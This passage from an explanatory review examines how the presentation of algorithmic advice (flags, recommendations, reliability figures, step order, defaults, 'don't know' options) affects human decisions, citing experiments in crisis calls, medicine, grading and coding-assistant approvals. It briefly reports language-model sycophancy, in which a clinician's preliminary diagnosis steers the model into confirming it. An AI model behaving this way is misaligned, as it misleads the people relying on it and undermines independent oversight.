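The results are odds ratios, so a figure of 1.54 for African-American men means that the odds of a police call were 1.54 times as high for them as for Caucasian men. For example, if clinicians called the police for 30% of Caucasian men, they would do so for about 40% of African-American men.

| Participants | Comparison | No machine | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
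|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | African-American against Caucasian | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians | Muslim against religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts | African-American against Caucasian | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts | Muslim against religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

All four figures for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1, and none of the others does. Clinicians were as easily swayed as everyone else.

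Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately, so their tables show that biased recommendations had an effect, but not that recommendations and flags differed. A rough comparison using the published intervals suggests that, for African-American men, the clinicians' odds ratio was about 1.4 times as high under recommendations as under flags, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.4, which includes no difference. For Muslim men, it was about 1.9 times as high, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.3. The evidence that flags protect clinicians from a biased model is therefore fairly good for religion and inconclusive for race.

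The flags that protected against the biased model also weakened the influence of the unbiased one. When the unbiased model suggested calling the police, a recommendation multiplied the odds that clinicians would call by 2.74, and a flag multiplied them by 1.57. Among non-experts the figures were 2.87 and 1.18, and the second was not significant. If a clinician would otherwise have called the police 30% of the time, a recommendation would raise that to about 54% and a flag to about 40%. A hotline with a good program would therefore lose some of its benefit by switching to flags. How much is unknown, because the experiment measured disparity and agreement with the model and did not score decisions as right or wrong. In the terms used earlier, flags may have lowered both u and w.

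Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's, for which the odds ratio was 0.87. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, flags let them tell good advice from bad, but the intervals for the two models overlap and chance could explain the difference.

The experiment predates the general use of chatbots, and people who now consult them every week may respond differently to the words "our model thinks". Later experiments in other settings have produced conflicting evidence on how much wording matters. In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), a randomised experiment, job seekers received the same recommendation as direct advice, as a report of what similar job seekers do, or with a warning about common biases. The three versions had broadly similar effects, and the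 content of the recommendation mattered much more than its presentation. But all three urged a change of behaviour, so the experiment did not compare an order with a bare finding. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) came closer to that comparison. Among its 529 participants, plainly stating how sustainable an option was did not change choices, but the same content did when the explanation used persuasive framing or described what other people choose.

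### The felt cost of overruling a recommendation

Under Adam and colleagues' instructions, the flag and the recommendation carried nearly the same information, since violence was the only reason to call the police. Yet people followed the recommendation more than the flag. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) built a mathematical model that could explain why. In it, a recommendation changes what people believe and also makes a mistake feel worse if they made it against advice.

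Suppose the operator considers the two mistakes equally bad, so her cut-off is 50%. From the call alone, she puts the risk of violence at 30%. Then the program displays "call the police", and because it is usually right, she raises her estimate to 40%. So far she has used the information well, and she should still send paramedics because 40% is below her cut-off.

But she also imagines the inquiry if the man attacks a paramedic after the system told her to call the police. McLaughlin and Spiess represent this dread as an extra cost, Δ_II, which she bears only if she goes against the cautious recommendation and turns out to be wrong. Her cut-off becomes

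c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

If the extra cost equals each of the original costs, the cut-off falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Her estimate of 40% is now above it, so she calls the police. The danger to the man and the paramedics has not changed, so the lower cut-off makes her decision worse.

A decision-maker can rationally worry more about a mistake made by overruling a recommendation than about one made by following it. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that doctors who cause harm may have to show that they did not deviate from accepted practice, and that a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the screening test approved the candidate. They also derive this extra worry from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, by assuming that people measure losses from the outcome of the recommended action. The worry is probably greater when the advice is cautious. A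 judge who jails a harmless defendant rarely learns of the mistake, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if free.

The model implies that people follow a recommendation more often as the extra penalty rises, and that they ignore knowledge the machine lacks. In the extreme, they overrule the machine only when they are certain. The distortion tends to be largest in hard cases, where either choice might be a mistake, and in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none.

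McLaughlin and Spiess propose three remedies. First, if people are reluctant to overrule a particular recommendation, a program can issue it less often than it would take that action when deciding alone. The best advice therefore differs from the best automatic decision. Second, the program can display a neutral "don't know" in uncertain cases, so the person learns that the risk is middling without being pressured. Third, a program that displays probabilities can withhold scores in the middle range, where they carry little information anyway, because people may read a high score as an implied recommendation, as a doctor does who feels that 80% means "order the test". Withholding these scores would harm only people who feel no pressure to follow an implied recommendation, and probably not much, since such scores barely helped people in the fact-checking experiment of Agarwal and colleagues.

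All of this depends on an assumption about how people feel, which McLaughlin and Spiess did not measure. The results from the crisis calls also fit a simpler explanation. "Risk of violence" does not state how large the risk is, so participants may have read the flag as a weaker claim than the recommendation. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the wording fixed and varying the consequences of wrongly overruling the machine. If people's feelings about wrongly overruling it affect their decisions, rewording will achieve little at a hotline that disciplines operators for ignoring flags, because operators will treat its flags as orders.

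### Evidence without an answer

A list of evidence for and against offers the operator nothing to overrule. Benk and Miller tested something close to it in their experiment on spotting themes in sets of words, which compared five conditions:

1. no machine;
2. a plain recommendation;
3. a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty;
4. a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations;
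5. tools for exploring the evidence and its uncertainty, with no recommendation.

Everyone solved ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without it. None of the conditions significantly changed accuracy or sensitivity (d′). The threshold (c) was 1.16 for people without a machine. A plain recommendation lowered it by 0.19. It fell by 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation, and by 0.21 when people could also explore other interpretations. Without a recommendation, it fell by 0.09, which was not significant.

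If d′ is 1, a person with a threshold of 1.16 finds about 25 of every 100 themes that are present and wrongly reports about 5 of every 100 that are absent. If the threshold falls by 0.19, the figures become 32 and 7, and overall accuracy rises by only two percentage points. On a crisis line, a similar change would send the police to more violent men but also to more harmless ones.

Thresholds also fell between the training and the test for people who saw plain or explained recommendations, but not for people who explored the evidence without a recommendation. Everyone's sensitivity improved with practice, most of all in the group that had no recommendation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds shifted like everyone else's.

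People who explored the evidence spent an average of 48.5 seconds on a puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw a plain recommendation. Over 100 cases, the difference comes to about 33 minutes. A crisis line could probably spare an extra 20 seconds on a serious call, but a screening clinic might not be able to on every image.

The study does not establish that evidence alone leaves the threshold unchanged. The estimated fall of 0.09 has a standard error of 0.06, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.21 to a slight rise, a range that includes the 0.19 fall for plain recommendations. The participants were members of the public who solved 20 puzzles each, and the knowledgeable ones were not professionals with years of practice. Benk and Miller tested one kind of explanation and say the result needs repeating with larger samples and in other settings.

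### Descriptions carry values too

Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that there is no clean division between a machine that supplies facts and a person who supplies values, although the case for flags, probabilities and evidence depends partly on that division. He agrees that a prescriptive system brings in the most value judgments, because it presupposes an aim, the acceptable means and a way of weighing side effects. But a descriptive system contains value judgments too, because its developers chose what to measure, which data to collect, how to clean them and whether the output had to meet some standard of fairness.

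On the crisis line, somebody had to define "violence" before a program could estimate its probability. If the training data recorded an incident as violent whenever officers made an arrest, the program will have partly learned whom the police tend to arrest. If shouting counts as violence, many frightened people will get a high score. Someone also chose which facts to list for and against. The flags in the experiment by Adam and colleagues were as biased as the recommendations because both came from the same biased model, although people followed the flags less.

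The same correct probability can be stated as "a 30% chance that he will be violent" or as "a 70% chance that he will not". The choice of wording matters to organisations that use a language model to turn figures into advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a test of seven language models, switching between a gain and a loss framing of the same probabilities changed the models' recommendation in 32% of cases. Nearly all of these changes were between a definite answer and "uncertain".

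Zeiser asks whose decision it is when a person follows a machine's recommendation. He imagines Susan, a recruiter who follows a program's ranking of candidates without knowing how it weighs experience against education. If the values in the program shape the outcome and she has never endorsed them, the decision is less hers than if she had understood and accepted them, even if the program makes no errors. He suggests letting people see and endorse the values in a system, or adjust them to match their own, but he doubts that current methods of explaining a model's output can fully reveal its values.

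Flags still differ from orders despite this objection. Zeiser accepts that descriptive systems reduce the more obvious problems, and he treats ownership of a decision as a matter of degree. But the objection does mean that a hotline cannot avoid value judgments by deleting the word "should". It can publish its definition of violence and the cut-off behind each flag, and let operators or their supervisors change the cut-off. If an operator sees only "risk of violence", she cannot tell that the flag appears at a 20% risk or decide whether she agrees with that figure.

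### "Accept?" and "What is your judgment?"

The question shown after the output can be about the advice ("The system recommends the police. Accept?") or about the case ("Whom are you sending?"). Benk and Miller distinguish between evaluating the case ("Is this a match?") and evaluating the advice ("Should I trust this output?"), and the two become mixed when a recommendation is on the screen.

The question "Accept?" prompts the operator to think about the program, and she can answer it from the program's reputation without considering the man. Her answers also make poor records, because a "yes" may mean that she reached the same conclusion, deferred to the program or was in a hurry. The question "Whom are you sending?" is about the case, and the organisation can compare her answer with the machine's.

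Two experiments suggest that designers cannot keep recommendations from shifting decisions just by asking people for their own judgment. Adam and colleagues asked people to choose between medical help and the police, without asking whether they accepted the model's suggestion. Benk and Miller asked everyone whether the theme was present. The recommendations still shifted people's decisions in both experiments. Neither experiment varied the question, so asking "Accept?" might have made the shifts larger.

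Simply showing people the machine's answer seems to have a strong effect on their decisions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors who saw only the AI's answer were wrong on 66% of the questions that the AI got wrong, and people from an online panel were wrong on 75.5%. People who saw no suggestion did significantly better on those questions. Asking people for their own judgment probably helps more before they see the advice than after. Doing so made trainee teachers less susceptible to misleading advice in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*.

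The question also has to fit the output. "Accept?" makes little sense after "Chance of violence: 30%", because an operator can agree with the figure and still not know whom to send. It makes more sense when the machine checks a decision the operator has already made, because she is then choosing whether to reconsider. If operators click "accept" nearly every time, the organisation should look at the calls where the machine turned out to be wrong.

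### Stating how often the machine is wrong

Many systems also tell users how reliable they are. "80% of recommendations are correct" and "20% of recommendations are wrong" contain the same information, but people often judge a treatment more favourably when they read its success rate rather than its failure rate. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether the same happens with advice from a machine.

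In one study, 175 students played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. They had to decide which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled each picture and was wrong on ten of the 60, always those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about reliability.

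On the pictures that the AI got wrong, people told it was "20% wrong" made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for people told its accuracy and 29% for people given no information. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but the two groups that received a figure did not differ significantly from each other. The only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no information, and only in the second half of the assisted pictures. Earlier results are also mixed. Vicente and Matute report that Lacson and colleagues found a difference between the two wordings when people searched for a letter among other letters, while Kim and Song found none in a survival exercise.

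Being aware of the AI's error rate was not enough to keep people from copying its errors. Afterwards, the group that had read nothing estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups' estimates, but it had copied the most errors. The influence also lasted after the researchers switched the AI off. That group still misclassified 19% of the same kind of picture, compared with 7% in the "20% wrong" group, although this difference was not significant.

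A general warning had a clearer effect. In a second experiment with 198 people, some read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. They made errors on about 17% of the pictures that the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% for those who had not read the warning. A third experiment added a group that worked without AI, which made fewer errors than the people who used it, even those who had read the warning.

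The warnings did not increase errors where the AI was right, but this is weak evidence about their effect on u, the uptake of right advice. The pictures were easy enough that people could classify nearly all of them unaided, so ignoring correct advice would rarely have caused an error. In a harder task, a warning might make people reject help they need.

A designer also has to choose which reliability figure to state, and on a crisis line that could matter more than whether the figure is worded as "right" or "wrong". Suppose that 50 of 1,000 calls involve a violent man, and that the program correctly classifies 80% of those calls and 80% of the rest. It correctly flags 40 calls and wrongly flags 190. "80% correct" is true of the program overall, but an operator looking at a flag needs to know that about five in six flags are wrong.

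### Naming the source

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) changed only who had supposedly made a recommendation. They sent 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, supposedly by either a colleague or an AI grading system. The mark was too low in the harsh version, where the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where the student had one right and deserved 2. A list showed which answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. The researchers then asked what grade the exercise deserved, which is the "What is your judgment?" form of the question.

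When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave a grade that was on average 1.38 points from the fair one, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the gap between the labels was 0.30 points, or 22%. Even with the colleague's label, teachers corrected only about half of a plainly visible three-point error. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

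Goulas and colleagues think that a harsh grader can seem more competent. Teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI overall, but the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. The researchers asked for these ratings after the teachers had chosen a grade, so the ratings may partly be justifications for that choice rather than reasons for it. Many teachers left the AI's harsh marks partly in place, even though their average willingness to let AI grade students was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5.

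The experiment had one exercise per teacher and no real students. Other labels can raise or lower reliance. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI described as having values, and cites earlier work in which people relied more on an AI described as an expert or a companion. Calling a program an "expert system" may therefore raise u and w together without making anyone better at spotting its mistakes.

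If crisis-line operators also take a severe recommendation as a sign of competence, they will correct a wrong "call the police" less often than a wrong "send medical help". A hotline can check this by counting how often operators overrule each kind of mistake.

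## Order of steps, defaults and the effort of disagreeing

The wording of a recommendation can influence the crisis-line operator only once she reads it. The designer also decides when she reads it, what the system does if she does nothing, and how much work it takes her to choose something else.

### Four orders

In a *machine-first* order, the operator sees the output together with the case. In the judge-first order, used in the lesion experiment, she sees it only after she has answered. *Delayed* advice appears after a fixed wait, which gives her time to think but does not require her to answer first. *On-request* advice appears only if she clicks for it.

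The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency of an early answer to influence later judgment. If "call the police" is already on the screen when the operator starts to read, she will probably pay more attention to the smashed window than to the absence of threats, and she may stop looking once she has found enough evidence to agree.

Machine suggestions can strongly influence decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.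 Right suggestions may have improved accuracy, so the gap between the figures probably overstates the harm that wrong ones did.

Committing first creates the opposite anchor, the person's own answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites research in which people who already hold an answer typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's, even where averaging the two would be more accurate. If an operator puts the risk of violence at 20% and the program then displays 50%, she would typically end up near 30%, when the average would be 35%. A judge-first order therefore tends to lower both u and w, because people keep more of their initial answers, whether right or wrong.

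| Order | Fits when | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-first | The machine is clearly more accurate, and somebody monitors it | People repeat the machine's mistakes on cases that they get right alone |
| Judge-first | The person is the stronger judge, or the organisation needs a record of disagreements | First answers almost never change, or people answer carelessly because they will get a second try |
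| Delayed | Cases allow time for thought | People do something else during the wait |
| On-request | The person can handle most cases alone | People ask on every case, or never |

### Forcing people to think

Doctors have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt their quick first impressions. Psychologists call such steps *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to machine recommendations in *To Trust or to Think*, which reports an experiment that predates today's chatbots.

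In one study, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement with a similar flavour and less carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Three "forcing" designs withheld the AI's suggestion until participants had answered, waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image, or asked for the suggestion with a click. Two ordinary designs immediately showed the suggestion with an explanation, and some participants got no suggestions.

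When the program was wrong about a meal, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs, 27% with the forcing designs and 49% with no machine. The forcing designs cut the share who copied the program's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. But across all the meals, the two kinds of design were indistinguishable, with people picking the right ingredient 56% and 57% of the time.

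A quarter of the meals had wrong advice. The averages imply that on the other meals, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and about 67% with the forcing designs. Forcing therefore gained 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lost about five when it was right, and because right advice was three times as common, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Forcing might have done better overall with a less accurate program.

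The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an initial answer to a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when its advice was wrong, so a designer who relies on satisfaction surveys may pick a less effective one. Forcing raised the share of fully correct answers under wrong advice from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the others, a change that was not significant.

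In the same year, Fogliato and colleagues compared the first two orders directly. According to Berger and colleagues, online workers read 40 offender profiles and predicted whether each person would be arrested again. They learned the true outcome for the first 14, and for the rest they received a prediction from a statistical tool trained on Pennsylvania sentencing records. Some workers saw the tool's prediction at once, while others made their own prediction first and could then revise it. The tool was right on only 67% of the cases that Berger and colleagues later reused.

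Fogliato and colleagues concluded that the two orders gave similar results. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the two groups differed in both the baseline score and the best score a rational person could have reached. One group may therefore have used the advice better than the other even though their raw scores were similar, and Guo and colleagues suggest reconsidering the conclusion.

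### Judging first among doctors

More recent experiments with medical staff give the judge-first order little support. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), compared orders in four diagnostic tasks, two of which included both machine-first and judge-first versions. For all four, they also simulated a "displaced" protocol, another name for the hybrid confirmation tree.

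| Task | Doctors alone | Machine alone | Machine-first | Judge-first | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 84% | 77% | 87% |
| Electrocardiograms | 54% | 70% | 82% | 66% | 63% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | not tested | 88% | 89% |
| Endoscopy videos | 77% | 82% | not tested | 80% | 85% |

On the MRI scans, 14 radiologists gained eight points when they saw the advice first, but only one point when they saw it after making their own judgments, which they hardly changed. In both direct comparisons, people who judged first scored below the machine alone, even though that order takes two human judgments per case and the machine-first order takes one.

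The displaced protocol did best in three tasks, but the researchers calculated its scores from recorded judgments, so no doctor worked that way. Its failure on electrocardiograms was predictable, because a tiebreaker who is right about half the time resolves disagreements little better than chance. With accuracies of 0.54 for people and 0.70 for the machine, the tree's formula gives 0.64, close to the 63% in the simulation.

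The machine-first score of 82% on the electrocardiograms is harder to believe. If errors were independent, people who were 54% accurate alone could reach 82% with this machine only by accepting at least 87% of its right advice and at most 26% of its wrong advice. People who could barely read the recordings unaided would have to be remarkably good at telling right advice from wrong. The experiment randomly divided 44 participants into two groups, so part of the difference may come from who happened to be in each.

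None of these tasks let the machine get worse over time, a situation in which judging first should help. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*), with data from October 2023 to May 2024. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant read that the program was 96% accurate, then classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the program's answer before judging, and half judged first.

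The program was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, then on 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three blocks. In the last block, the picture shown with each sound also came from a different recording, as a clue that something was wrong. Participants' accuracy with advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The judge-first group did no better overall, and in the last block it scored 52.1%, compared with 64.6% for the machine-first group.

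That gap is easy to overstate. The groups responded differently across the blocks, and the difference was statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the last block alone, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is roughly −2 to 27 points. It is also unusual for a program to fail by going from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. The safer conclusion is that judging first did not help in the situation for which its advocates recommend it.

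The judge-first group's first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. In the last block the machine was always wrong, so anyone who disagreed with it was right. Every point the group lost after seeing the advice therefore came from someone changing a correct answer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the program, since their confidence in their first answers fell even though those answers did not get worse.

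The doubt was reasonable given what they had been told. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes that the machine is right 96% of the time. When they disagree, the machine is right in about 86% of cases (0.192 out of 0.192 + 0.032), so she should usually switch. But the frequency of disagreement should have alarmed her. She would expect to disagree with a 96% accurate machine on about two sounds in ten, and with one that is always wrong on about eight. Yet only three people in each group reported the decline unprompted, and only 37.5% of participants said they had noticed reduced reliability when the researchers asked directly.

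If doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the program's, software can count how often the two disagree, and it can do so better than people can. The count doesn't require knowing the true diagnoses, and a hospital could suspend the program when the disagreement rate doubles. This may be the best reason to ask for a first answer, because the doctor only has to record a judgment, whereas the common rationale depends on her noticing the program's fault herself.

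Patients may want the doctor to judge before the AI even if this order doesn't improve accuracy. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, members of the public who read descriptions of consultations found that order more reassuring. If the AI is a language model, the clinic also has to keep the doctor's first answer out of the prompt. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's preliminary diagnosis can steer the model, and that the model's confident reply then seems to confirm it. As an idea for testing, the paper suggests recording both judgments before either side sees the other's.

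### Defaults and the price of disagreeing

A default is what happens if the person does nothing, and it can have a large effect. Automatic enrolment, for example, raised participation in retirement plans from 49% to 86%. Other well-known nudges have much smaller effects. Frey and Ethayarajh also cite letters comparing households' electricity use with their neighbours', which cut consumption by about 2%.

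A designer shouldn't expect a pre-ticked box in a clinic to shift choices by 37 points. A new employee may have no firm view about pensions, but a dermatologist usually has one about the lesion she is examining. Defaults should matter most when people are nearly undecided, and a small extension of the crisis-line calculation shows why.

Suppose the operator considers the two mistakes equally bad, so she should call the police when the risk of violence is above 50%. If the screen has already selected "police", sending paramedics takes extra work, which we can call k. She will now call the police whenever the risk is above

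p* = (c_I − k) / (c_I + c_II)

and if the screen has selected "paramedics" instead, the k in the formula changes sign. Let each mistake cost 1 and the extra work 0.2. The cut-off is 40% with one default and 60% with the other, so the screen decides every call that she would put between those figures. Calls at 10% or 90% come out the same either way.

A value as high as 0.2 for a minute's typing, relative to an injured paramedic, may be realistic because the operator does the typing herself and someone else suffers the injury. Late in a shift, the effort may feel large to her relative to the risk. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, she bears the penalty only if she overrules the advice and turns out to be wrong, whereas she has to make the effort every time she overrules it, even when she is right.

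Each of the common interface features sets k in its own way.

*Prefilled answers.* The marks that Goulas and colleagues showed to teachers were, in effect, prefilled answers, and many teachers left them partly in place. Medical software now prefills whole reports. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a review of heart ultrasound, warns that cardiologists then check measurements instead of making them, which invites automation bias in busy departments. This is the reviewers' opinion, not a measured effect. They recommend showing cardiologists things they can inspect, such as the outline the program drew around the heart chamber, the image quality, and an explicit alert when the program has failed. A cautious designer could also leave fields blank where a mistake would matter most.

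A recruiter who reads applications in the order a program ranks them may fill the vacancy before she reaches the fortieth candidate. His position on the list has then acted as a default, because he lost the job without anyone deciding to reject him. Grouping candidates into bands by score and shuffling the order within each band would weaken this effect and still save the recruiter time. If list position is affecting decisions in this way, the hiring rate would drop steeply down the list even among candidates with nearly equal scores.

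If accepting a recommendation takes one click and changing it opens a form, disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. That extra effort is the same whether the machine is right or wrong, so the design will raise both u and w, and it mainly suits people who are less accurate than the machine.

Requiring written reasons for overruling a recommendation creates a useful record, but it also adds effort (k) for people who disagree and none for those who agree. An organisation that wants the record without this pressure to agree can ask everyone for a short reason, or ask a random sample of people on both sides. If it asks only those who overrule, it should look for stock phrases, which indicate that people are writing their reasons without thinking.

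Effort also affects whether people use a machine at all. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports a trial in British general practice in which an AI stethoscope did not significantly increase heart failure diagnoses overall, mainly because many doctors did not use it consistently. Doctors who used it as intended detected heart disease faster and more often, though they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Many people are likely to go without advice if they have to request it or use an extra device to get it.

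### Asking for approval again and again

Some machines act instead of advising. An AI coding assistant can edit files, install software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Many ask for permission before each step, so the programmer makes a long series of one-click decisions, and approving is the right choice in nearly all of them.

An organisation can learn almost nothing about the quality of this oversight from a high approval rate. Suppose an assistant makes 200 requests in a day and two are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and one who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100%. A third reviewer, who rejects ten requests at random, approves 95% and looks the most vigilant, but has only a one-in-twenty chance of stopping each harmful request. To tell these reviewers apart, the organisation has to know which requests were harmful and count how many of those each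 reviewer stopped. It can plant harmful requests itself or identify them by reviewing the log afterwards.

The arithmetic is also a reason to ask less often. If reading a request properly takes 15 seconds, the 200 requests take 50 minutes, and few people will keep that up for two catches a day. With selective automation, here too, the assistant can proceed without asking where a mistake is easy to undo and stop where it is not, so that prompts become rare enough to read. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, describes a similar pattern for air traffic control but does not test it. The AI drafts a queue of routes, sends conflicting items to the manager for manual handling, and keeps every clearance reversible until transmission.

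Replacing a tired human reviewer with a second AI system would remove the fatigue, but the default might still sway the second system. Frey and Ethayarajh cite recent experiments in which AI agents were more susceptible than people to choice architecture designed for people.

### The option not to answer

Every arrangement discussed so far assumes that the person gives an answer. But "I can't tell from this photograph" is often the right response, because it can lead to taking a better photograph or asking a more experienced colleague. Seeing a machine's answer seems to make people much less likely to say they can't tell.

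Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline any question. The researchers chose questions that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the model gave some form of "I don't know" in 36% of responses, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. Later experiments varied the stakes and how the advice appeared. When money was at stake, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing.

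| Experiment | Advice | Money at stake | Declined, without → with machine | Correct, without → with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | No | 36% → 6% | not reported |
| 1b | On request | No | 44% → 3% | not reported |
| 2 | On request | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | On request | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | On request | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
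| 4 | Automatic | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Automatic | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Incentives only partly helped. People with money at stake asked for advice slightly less often (in experiment 3, 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3) and got more answers right. In experiments 3 and 4, they also declined a little more often, but still far less than people without the machine. Under the payment rule in experiment 4, the average person without the machine would have lost about 4 cents over the six questions, compared with about 39 cents for the average person with it.

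The last two experiments were almost identical, except that advice came on request in one and automatically in the other. The rates of declining hardly differed. When people can get advice with one click and nearly always do, an on-request design is effectively a machine-first design.

Sensible delegation could still explain the drop, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot because the machine was usually wrong. The participants did not know that it was wrong, and someone who reasonably expects a language model to know about films should answer whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. Reported confidence fits this reading, since without money at stake it averaged 30 out of 100 among people without the machine and 76 among people with it. The experiments do show that people could not reliably tell from the answers that the model fails on this topic. People also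 gave up answers of their own, since the machine reduced the number of correct answers as well as the number of blanks.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how far abstention falls when the machine is usually right. Newer models answered most of the same film questions correctly. With such a model, many of the lost "I don't know" responses would have become right answers, as intended. The drop in abstention is dangerous when the machine has no more information than the person, as with the blurred photograph.

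Experiment 2 asked people to rate their confidence after every question, and even those without the machine declined to answer only 17% of the time, about half the rate in the other experiments. The researchers suspect that the rating encouraged guessing, and they dropped it from the next experiment. A form that requires a diagnosis and a confidence score may have the same effect. A better form would list "cannot tell" beside the other answers, make it take the same number of clicks, and send those cases somewhere useful.

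The machine can also withhold advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) lists possible grounds, including the model's uncertainty, the difficulty of the task and the characteristics of the user. It also separates two effects of abstention. Withholding advice on cases the model handles poorly improves the average quality of the advice given, and it may also change how people treat the advice that remains. To isolate the second effect, the experiment gave only correct advice. One group received it on all eight tasks, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of them. A clinic that adds a "don't know" message to its program should likewise compare how people respond to identical advice with and without such messages.

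### When steering is legitimate

A default that favours the machine's answer will change some decisions, and the people making them may never notice. People disagree about whether it is acceptable for designers to set such defaults.

The case for steering starts from the fact that every screen has to show something first and do something if the operator does nothing. Designers can't avoid having a default, so they may as well choose one that helps. Nudges also leave people free to choose, because they remove no options and, as Frey and Ethayarajh note, must be easy to avoid. A nudge towards the machine's answer would help the dermatologist who is less accurate than the machine make more correct diagnoses.

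The case against defaults comes from the philosophy of manipulation. Piumsomboon sets out three accounts of what makes an influence manipulative: it bypasses a person's reasoning, tricks her into a false belief, or puts her under pressure that is hard to resist. A default can do all three. It works partly through inattention, a pre-ticked box may look like an official instruction, and a form that appears only when she disagrees puts pressure on her to agree.

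Piumsomboon proposes three requirements in reply. The system should show its intentions and uncertainty, it should adjust its support as the user's skill grows, and users must be able to refuse or reverse what it does. These are sensible minimum conditions, and a designer can check the last one by measuring how long it takes to overrule the machine. But the framework has no experimental evidence behind it, and disclosure may accomplish little, since a doctor who knows that the program filled in the report can still be too busy to check it. Piumsomboon also concedes that deciding what to show is a value judgment, which is close to Zeiser's point about descriptive flags.

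Both sides take their examples from settings where the person steered is also the person affected, such as an employee who can opt out of a pension she was enrolled in by default. When a default steers a dermatologist, the patient bears the consequences but hasn't seen the default and can't override it. The doctor's freedom to click "change" therefore cannot make the steering acceptable to the patient. The obvious alternative justification is evidence that patients do better, broken down by the kind of error.

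Steering also conflicts with the reason for having a person there. If a law or a hospital requires a human decision as a check on the machine, a default strong enough to make people agree almost every time removes that check. The doctor still signs off and remains answerable for decisions that the layout determined. Where the evidence shows that the machine should decide a class of cases, it is usually more honest to automate that class openly. Defaults are easier to defend when they favour caution. Keeping a lesion on the list until somebody has looked at it, for example, protects the patient from inattention without pressing anyone to agree with the machine.

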